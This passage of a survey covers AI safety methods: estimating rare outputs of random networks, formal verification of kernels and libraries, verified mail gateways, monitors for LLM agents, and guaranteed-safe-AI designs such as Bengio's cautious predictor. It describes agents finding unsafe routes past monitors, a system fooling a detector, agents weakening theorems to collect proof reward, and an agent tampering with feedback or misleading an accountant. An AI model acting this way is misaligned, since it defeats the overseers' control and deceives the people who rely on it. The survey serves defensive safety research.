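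By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had methods for several mathematical test cases, including the probability that random true-or-false values satisfy a random list of conditions. It had also made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues then achieved the goal for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their method estimates the average output of a particular MLP with random weights when its inputs follow bell curves. It calculates how the inputs' statistics, called cumulants, change from layer to layer, without running the network. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances,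 and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve.

Tracking covariances lets the method avoid the mistake interval arithmetic makes with the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). If x follows a standard bell curve, each neuron has a variance of about 0.34. Treating the neurons as independent gives y a variance of 0.68. But their covariance is also 0.34, and including it gives the correct variance, 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.

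Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, their best method needs only about 1/n as much time as sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers neurons that compute polynomials, whereas the experiments used ReLU. In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code.

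The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random tests would have about a 1% chance of producing such an event.

The centre then ran a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve these estimates. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best first-phase methods tended to be variations of sampling. A contestant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from the centre's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32.

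This fits a formula that Wu and colleagues conjectured, in which the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)^K for a network with L layers of width n and cumulants up to order K. When K is 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width multiplies that bound by 512. For the second phase, the organisers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make methods like the centre's more competitive. The contestant 504aldo, whose code was written entirely by Anthropic's Claude, reported in *Everything we tried* that analytic estimates then beat sampling by a factor of 200. The contest supports the method for wide, fairly shallow networks, but the first phase gives reason to doubt that the same advantage would hold at greater depth.

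### From random weights to trained ones

All these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. This is much harder because training can make particular high-order relations important, and the method ignores them. The centre admits that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

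If the next step succeeded, developers could train a network to lower its estimated probability of disaster, including disasters that never occurred during training. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that explanations exist, but less likely than not that finding them is tractable. He puts the chance of achieving the centre's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

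A working estimator would still need a formal definition of disaster and a description of the inputs the system will receive, including those an attacker would choose. The centre also plans to search for dangerous inputs during training, using a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, but it acknowledges that a system smarter than the detector could fool the detector. If the explanation has to come from observing training, an outside inspector would depend on the developer's record of it.

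## Proving properties of the software around a model

Much of the office agent is ordinary code. The neural network produces text, and conventional programs turn that text into database queries and emails, check permissions and deliver the results. Unlike the network's weights, this code was written by programmers for reasons they could state, and a proof can follow those reasons.

Verifying this code doesn't make the network safer. A program that provably multiplies matrices correctly will run a malicious network as correctly as a harmless one. But proofs about the surrounding software can limit what the network's output can do. The earlier argument that a mail filter keeps records inside the company holds only if the filter works, and a real filter may have bugs.

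### How a proof covers every message

Suppose a mail gateway should send a message only if every recipient is on the company's list. The message has k recipients, numbered from 0 to k − 1. The gateway sets a variable *ok* to true and a counter *i* to 0. While *i* differs from k, it sets *ok* to false if recipient *i* is not on the list, then adds 1 to *i*. When the loop ends, it sends the message if *ok* is still true.

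The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every round of the loop. Here the invariant is "if *ok* is true, all recipients before number *i* are on the list".

1. At the start *i* is 0, so there are no earlier recipients and the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds before a round and *ok* is true afterwards, then *ok* was true before the round and recipient *i* is on the list. The invariant therefore still holds after *i* goes up by 1.
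3. At the end *i* equals k, so if *ok* is true, all k recipients are on the list.

These three steps cover messages with any number of recipients. Testing every number up to 100 could still miss a serious bug. If the gateway stores k in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, it records 256 recipients as 0. The loop then ends before its first round with *ok* still true, so the message is sent even if all 256 recipients are strangers.

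The proof above misses this bug too, because it treats k as an ordinary whole number. A proof about the compiled program, in which k is eight bits of memory, would fail at the third step. Verification engineers therefore try to reason about something as close as possible to what the machine runs.

### seL4 and its cost

In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof of functional correctness for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system, reduced to a few essential jobs such as dividing memory between programs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) defines functional correctness as the code doing exactly what its specification says for every input.

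The method is called refinement. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then a more detailed design, and finally the C code. They proved that the design can do only what the specification allows, and that the code can do only what the design allows. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed every step.

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Langley recounts in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and programming. Langley also describes working on a proof for hours and then realising that the statement is false.

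Writing proofs by hand was so expensive that hardly anyone verified ordinary software. AI can now write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense" when they write proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### A kernel verified in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof took 102 days and runs to about 1.6 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. That is about 240 lines of proof for each line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. But if the two researchers worked on nothing else, the labour comes to little more than half a person-year. They planned the proof themselves,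 and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages in reply. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might interleave their work, and the theorem also covers sudden power failures.

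The theorem also covers programs that nobody has verified. A user can run any program in a sandbox, a restricted environment. The program can print anything until the next restart, but it can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it was given access to at the start. Like the proof about the mail filter, this guarantee holds however the program inside behaves.

The theorem has two gaps that matter for the office agent. It limits what the system may print but doesn't require any output, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out data leaking from one program to another. The strict version of the office rule, which compares two runs with different records, forbids this kind of leak, so the xv6 proof could not establish it.

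The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel, and a bug in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, on which the proof relies. Attempting a proof is a good way to find errors in a model that make the theorem false or hard to prove. An error that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

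### From tests to proofs in 123 libraries

Software companies commonly look for bugs by fuzzing: running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library has one or more test entry points, small functions that pass a string of bytes from the fuzzer to the library's code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal methods specialist, turned such tests into proofs. Claude wrote the proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A memory-safety error occurs when a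 program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, for example past the end of a list, and attackers can often use such errors to take control. An assertion fails when a condition the programmer expected to be true at some point in the program is false.

The proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a negligible fraction of them. If a crash happens only when four particular bytes have specific values, a purely random input triggers it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Real fuzzers do better by learning which inputs reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss such a case for years. A proof that the program never crashes has to cover that case, so it can't be completed while the bug remains. Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

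*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total that works out at about 750,000 lines per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. Nobody will ever read that many lines, but reading them is unnecessary if the checker works.

The property is much weaker than the one for seL4. A program that opened a picture file, ignored its contents and exited normally would satisfy it. But this weakness probably made the project feasible on such a scale. "Exits without crashing" means the same for a picture decoder as for a font parser, so the researchers could use one definition for all 123 libraries, whereas functional correctness would have required a separate specification for each.

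The guarantee also applies only to code that the entry points can reach, on a modelled RISC-V processor under a modelled version of Linux. Most office servers have x86 processors, and the theorem doesn't cover a library compiled for x86, because its instructions are different. The same source code may well behave the same way on both processors, but relying on that means trusting the compiler, which proofs about compiled code are meant to avoid.

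Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86. Zellic and V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Leip says x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V instructions but much more widely used.

### Forecasts for compilers, Linux and chips

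In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving forecast verified compilers, a memory-safe Linux and a fully verified chip by the end of 2027, giving each a probability above 80%.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, has existed for years. GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, is much larger. In June 2025 Mike Dodds wrote in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* that people basically know how to verify GCC but that doing so would be absurdly expensive. If expense was the only obstacle, Irving's forecast for compilers looks reasonable.

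Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, so a proof with as many lines per line of code as the one for xv6 would be billions of lines long. Memory safety is a weaker property and might need a shorter proof. Developers could also rewrite parts of Linux in a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could cause memory errors.

Modern processors execute instructions out of order to save time. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) gives a proof, written mostly by AI agents, that a design of this type, with any number of cores, behaves only in ways allowed by a simpler description in which instructions run in order. Ensuring this is a large part of what makes a processor hard to design correctly, but a physical chip can also have manufacturing defects, which no proof about the design would reveal.

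Irving also warned about specifications written by AI. When people wrote both the specification and the proof, the proof took so long that they had years to notice if they had specified the wrong thing. An AI system can produce both in an afternoon, which leaves people much less time to notice such a mistake.

### Bugs outside the theorem

A blogger at kirancodes.me tested what the proofs of lean-zip, a compression library verified in Lean, do not cover. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up, then left it to search for bugs overnight. Claude launched 16 fuzzers in parallel. The 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the library's own code, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

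The fuzzers did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One, in a part of the library that had no specification, let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The results are strong evidence that the proofs worked where they applied, and they also show that an attacker would look next at the code outside them.

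The proof checker can have bugs as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as correct. Anthropic's genuine formal proof has 13 million lines. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have fixed it. One precaution is to use a second, independently written checker. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, so a false theorem would now pass both checkers only if each had a flaw that let it through.

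Harmful code can also enter a program after somebody has verified its source. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* reports 22 theorems that agents proved about parts of liblzma, another compression library, while people kept control of the specifications and models. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor hidden in that library's release files. A memory-safety proof about the decoder's source code would not have revealed it, because the backdoor was elsewhere and didn't depend on a memory error.

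A proof that software never crashes also doesn't rule out logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, if the mail gateway accepts any address that ends in "firm.example", it will also accept "thief@notfirm.example" without crashing. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but is little reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people mean many different things by the term.

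### Who writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn that when AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, errors in the model or the specification can go unnoticed.

Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that etcd is based on. This formal model passed every check but reflected little of etcd's actual code. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

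Specifications can fail in the same way. One AI translator was given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45), and it produced a theorem in which x has to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is empty, like the rule with the mistyped address pattern, and the checker would accept a proof that the answer is 51. An agent that earns reward for completed proofs has an incentive to weaken theorems in this way, because that is often easier than fixing the program.

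Engineers have some defences. They can use a verified tool to translate the program into the proof assistant's language, so that no AI has to interpret the code. They can also run the model and the program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which takes little effort but catches only some of the differences. In the more careful projects, people also read the definitions. For the multiprocessor, the researchers manually reviewed about 500 lines of definitions that an agent had rewritten, which is a realistic amount to read, unlike a million lines of proof.

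This works only if somebody can write down the right specification. Dodds argues that this is possible for compilers, parsers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, but that these are a tiny and unrepresentative group. Such programs have clear boundaries, and their users agree on what they should do. Nobody has a formal specification of a web browser, and Dodds doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent one. On this view, as proofs become easier to produce, the programs that can be specified will soon become safe, and the others will stay much as they were. An AI agent that answers arbitrary requests is more like a browser than a compiler.

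### A verified gateway for the office agent

Checking whether an address is on a list is very easy to specify, so the company could have its mail gateway verified. The company would also need to know that the agent cannot send email any other way, which depends on the operating system and the network. The sandbox theorem for xv6 is an example of a proof about an operating system.

Two verified programs can still interpret the same input differently. If an address contains an unusual sequence of quotation marks, the gateway may parse it as a colleague's address while the mail server behind it parses it as a stranger's. The message then goes to the stranger, even though each program may satisfy its own specification. To rule this out, the company would have to prove a property of the two programs together or have the gateway rewrite the address in an unambiguous form.

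If all of this works, the gateway handles the agent's messages as follows.

| What the agent does | What the gateway does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a record to an unlisted address | Blocks it | The record stays inside |
| Emails a record to a listed colleague whose mailbox forwards to a private account | Sends it | The record leaves the company |
| Tells a listed accountant that a supplier has confirmed new bank details, after the supplier did so | Sends it | The accountant pays the supplier |
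| Sends the accountant the same words when nobody has confirmed anything | Sends it | The accountant may pay a thief |

The last two messages are byte-for-byte identical, so the gateway can't distinguish them. It might catch this particular lie if it had access to records of the supplier's telephone calls. Catching misleading messages in general would require the missing definition of deception and a model of the outside world. Proofs about such models have their own difficulties.

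Verified software is more useful where the harm is a recognisable action. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that protect an AI model's weights from theft by the most capable governments. They would combine formally verified protocols with data diodes, which physically let data through in only one direction. RAND believes companies could build these data centres with existing technology, but their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for most ordinary uses. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and frameworks for agents' permissions third.

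### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Even if a gateway blocks every forbidden email, the agent may still fail to do its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents based on language models. It measures success by the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a safety rule.

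In one of these studies, agents used software tools to carry out transactions while a monitor blocked 94% of their unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax".

A monitor with a high blocking rate can still let an unsafe action through over a long task. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts and the monitor stops each with probability 0.94, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. For fifty attempts it is under 5%. A verified gateway is more reliable for the one action it controls, because it blocks unlisted recipients every time. But the agent may still post the record to a shared web page, which the gateway's specification does not cover, or leave the customer without an answer.

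The survey found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature form of enforcement. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and a harmful plan can consist entirely of permitted steps. For example, an agent might look up which customers are in debt, write a harmless-looking list of their names, and send it to a colleague it is allowed to email but who was never supposed to know about the debts.

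Writing the specification is the main obstacle here too. On one benchmark, language models translated instructions into a formal planning language with the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases, so an automatic check against such a translation would usually enforce the wrong rule.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main findings as very low, the bottom grade on their scale, and each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study. Better agents may be better at finding a safe route after a monitor has blocked an unsafe one, but also at finding unsafe routes that the monitor doesn't cover. The company can reduce failed tasks by adding customers to the gateway's list, but the proof then doesn't limit what the agent tells those customers.

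## Designs meant to come with a safety guarantee

A mail gateway's specification covers messages, but the harm a message does depends on what people do after reading it. Some researchers therefore want a guarantee, before deployment, about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply a number, such as an upper limit on the yearly frequency of serious accidents. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

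In the typical design, the AI system proposes an action, such as a new setting for a power station, and the action goes ahead only if a checker can show that it is safe enough. The proof is about what the action would do in the world, so, as with the mail filter, nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights.

### World model, specification and verifier

The guarantee has three components. A world model describes the effects of each possible output of the AI system, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. These supply the model, the property and the deduction that any safety argument needs. None of them supplies the correspondence assumption, although the definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

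Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | A weak version | A middling version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: an opaque simulator learned from data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (levels 0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
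| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

One system can mix levels, such as by using an exact model of its sensors and a rough model of the people around it. The earlier proof about the office's mail filter has a level 3 specification, and its verifier is at level 10 because the proof is also short enough for a person to read.

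Unlike most reward functions, a specification can be satisfied completely, and a system that has done so has nothing more to gain. This removes some of the pressure behind Goodhart's law, but if the specification uses a proxy for harm, harmful actions may still satisfy it.

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier measures how much it has not yet covered. The official definition also accepts an estimate that would converge on a valid bound with unlimited computing, which is closer to thorough testing than to proof. Nora Ammann, a co-author, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that nobody can trust such an estimate at any given moment, because the search may have missed a whole class of failures.

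A level 9 verifier can bound the probability of harm without examining every possible future. It can use a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and is not expected to rise at any step. If the score starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 0.001. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with a tenth of a penny, plays only fair games and cannot borrow. The gambler's chance of ever reaching one pound is at most one in a thousand, because a higher chance would mean making a profit on average, which fair games don't allow. A neural network can search for the score, and the verifier then only has to confirm the three conditions.

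### A bound and a missing channel

Suppose a verifier proves that, in the world model, the office agent leaks a record with probability at most 10⁻⁹ at each step. The probability of at least one leak in a million steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps:

10⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻³.

This holds even if the steps influence one another.

Now suppose that the agent can also create calendar invitations, that outsiders can read them, and that the world model contains no calendar. If each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of putting part of a record into an invitation, the probability of a leak by this route is

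1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The limit of 10⁻³ is still proven for the model, but it no longer applies to the office. Running the verifier again would not reveal the problem, because the verifier checks only the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a million steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is 10⁻⁹ but 37% if ε is 10⁻⁶. ε has to come from outside the proof. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion error-free steps, which is as much testing as the proof was meant to avoid. Past experience may also mislead, because an agent that searches for actions the verifier will accept may find those the model wrongly treats as safe.

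The main defence is to use a cautious model, called a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can really happen and usually more. For example, a model that only keeps a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. In the office, engineers could assume that any output they haven't modelled could reveal any record to anyone. The verifier would then reject the agent until the company disabled the calendar.

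Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by listing their possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. But if the list includes staff forwarding any email to anyone, the verifier will reject every agent that emails records to staff. If the list leaves out forwarding, such an agent passes, but the description of the staff is false. Somebody has to find a description that is both true and narrow enough to be useful.

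Engineers can also look for errors in the model while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two disagree. Ammann describes an arrangement in which the verifier only has to check a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still restore safety, rather than prove that the advanced system is safe indefinitely. This would suit a power grid, where a backup controller may be able to bring the voltage back to normal, but it would not help with a leaked record, because no backup can undo the leak.

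### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want powerful computers to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and secure hardware to enforce similar rules on drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. An untrusted AI system could write both the programs and the proofs, because proofs are easy to check. One existing checker has about 300 lines of code. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, which engineers would translate into ordinary, verifiable software before using them. Tegmark and Omohundro call this approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas.

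Tegmark and Omohundro's argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem). That theorem implies that if a property cannot be proved from a list of assumptions, some mathematical structure satisfies the assumptions and violates the property. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that a system with no proof of safety must have a flaw, which a powerful adversary may find and exploit.

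If no proof exists that a completely described finite machine is safe, then it is unsafe, because a list of all the states a safe machine reaches would prove that it never reaches a bad one. But that list may have 2³⁰⁰ entries, so engineers who have failed to find a proof may still have a safe machine whose proofs are all too long to write down. If the assumptions describe the machine's surroundings only in part, the machine may be safe even when no proof exists, because the world in which the safety property fails fits the assumptions but may not be the real one.

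The reverse problem is more serious. A proof about a lock or a computer chip only rules things out in a model of that lock or chip. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible, but they acknowledge that engineers still need a framework for bounding the errors in such models. Their argument does support the more modest conclusion that proof is especially valuable against an adversary who searches for untested cases. Dalrymple and colleagues claim less for their approach, presenting it as part of a portfolio and accepting that other routes, such as extracting a readable policy from a network, might also lead to quantitative guarantees.

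### Bounding harm with a cautious predictor

Engineers can write a world model for an aircraft's controls by hand, but nobody can write one for how customers or colleagues behave. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a system that learns many theories of the world and uses the more cautious ones to judge each action. One theory is assumed to be right, but the system doesn't know which. A majority vote among the theories could go against the right one. Following whichever theory predicts the most harm is safe but may rule out almost every action. As a compromise, the system ignores theories that have become implausible.

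A theory's plausibility here is its Bayesian posterior probability. This starts at a prior value, then rises if the theory predicts the data better than its rivals and falls if it predicts them worse. Suppose the office agent wants to send an outsider a file whose contents are uncertain.

| Theory about the file | Plausibility | Probability of harm from sending it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a public price list | 0.90 | 0.001 |
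| It lists customers' debts | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| It is an unsigned contract | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by plausibility, is about 6%. The cautious rule goes through the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the running total, which includes that theory. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and uses the higher of their estimates, 60%. With α = 0.2, it keeps only the first and uses its estimate of 0.1%.

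The theorem holds when α is less than δp, where p is the prior probability of the true theory and δ is the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule never underestimates the true probability of harm. The proof resembles the argument about the gambler. On average, the inverse of the true theory's plausibility does not rise as data come in, so the chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the true theory's plausibility stays above δp, and therefore above α, so the rule always keeps that theory. The theorem still holds if the world changes and the agent's own actions influence the data.

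This protection can let very implausible theories block actions. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸, so a theory with a plausibility of about one in a hundred million could block an action. The theorem also assumes that the true theory's prior probability is above zero. If every theory in the system leaves out the calendar, choosing the most cautious one does not help.

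Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a guarantee with δ = 1% would require α below about 10⁻⁵. Over 10,000 episodes, the rule with a small α prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every action. With α close to 1, it allowed frequent explosions. At intermediate values of α, it performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, which comes with no such guarantee.

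The method might also help with an agent that tampers with its own feedback. Before any tampering, the theories "harm is what happens" and "harm is what the log records" predict the same data, so with a small enough α the rule keeps both. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the rule can block the first attempt. The problems that Bengio and colleagues leave open include how to compute the plausibilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a learned estimate of risk.

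A neural network that estimates risk could also have goals of its own and understate the danger of actions that serve them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) tries to rule this out for a design called Scientist AI. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop it, compares the predictor to a scientist who wants to understand the world rather than change it.

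Two features of the training are meant to produce such a predictor. The first is that the training data attributes claims to the people who made them. "The file is harmless" becomes "a colleague wrote that the file is harmless", so the network learns to explain why people make claims instead of imitating those people. The second is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy after deployment could increase its reward by making the world more predictable. The Scientist AI predictor instead learns only from a fixed set of data.

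The 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 10⁻⁹.

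The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the guarantee is useful only if R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues measure neither for a real network. They argue that R is small because a serious disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of harm. If 100 underestimates were needed and each had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. But a network uses the same weights for every answer, so a single internal feature that lowers all estimates of harm could produce all 100 at once. They expect training to penalise such a pattern because it makes predictions less accurate. That is plausible for common harms, but less so for disasters about which the data contain little evidence. They also argue, but do not prove, that C is small because nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors.

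Even if both numbers are small, the theorem measures safety against the ideal Bayesian estimate from the available data, which may be wrong. It does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The paper also specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends the predictor as one safeguard among several. For example, the predictor could estimate the harm from a proposed software patch while independent controls check the rest of the system.

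### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is trying to turn guaranteed safe AI into working technology. Its programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA (2024) announced three technical areas, covering mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

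The programme's structure and aim have both changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, for which it had set aside £18 million, and later moved the money to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that commercial models would probably soon have many of the skills the programme had planned to develop. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason in its current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026): timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

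The programme now has two areas, tools and applications. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and to help people review the specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and air traffic control. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a helicopter, which showed that this kind of protection can work.

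This greatly changes what the guarantees protect. A gatekeeper would limit what a powerful AI system can do, whereas a verified firewall protects one possible target, whoever attacks it, but attackers can still try others. The firewall is also much more likely to be useful soon, because it requires no agreement among AI companies or governments.

So far, the programme has mostly delivered groundwork. ARIA has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, including work on the kind of danger score described above. ARIA also reports that a team working on medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply chains. None of this work has yet produced an advanced AI system that operates under a safety guarantee. The programme ends in 2027. One open question Ammann lists is how much AI models of uncertain reliability can help the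 programme.

### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, so any guarantee will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed but no proof that it would land safely on Mars.

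Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a true limit, which is possible without a complete description. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would not require simulating a human body, though it would also reject some useful gene therapies. The reply answers the demand for completeness well, but it assumes that biologists know all the relevant proteins and can predict how each pair interacts. The check also covers only one kind of harm, since a virus that cannot enter human cells may still destroy crops.

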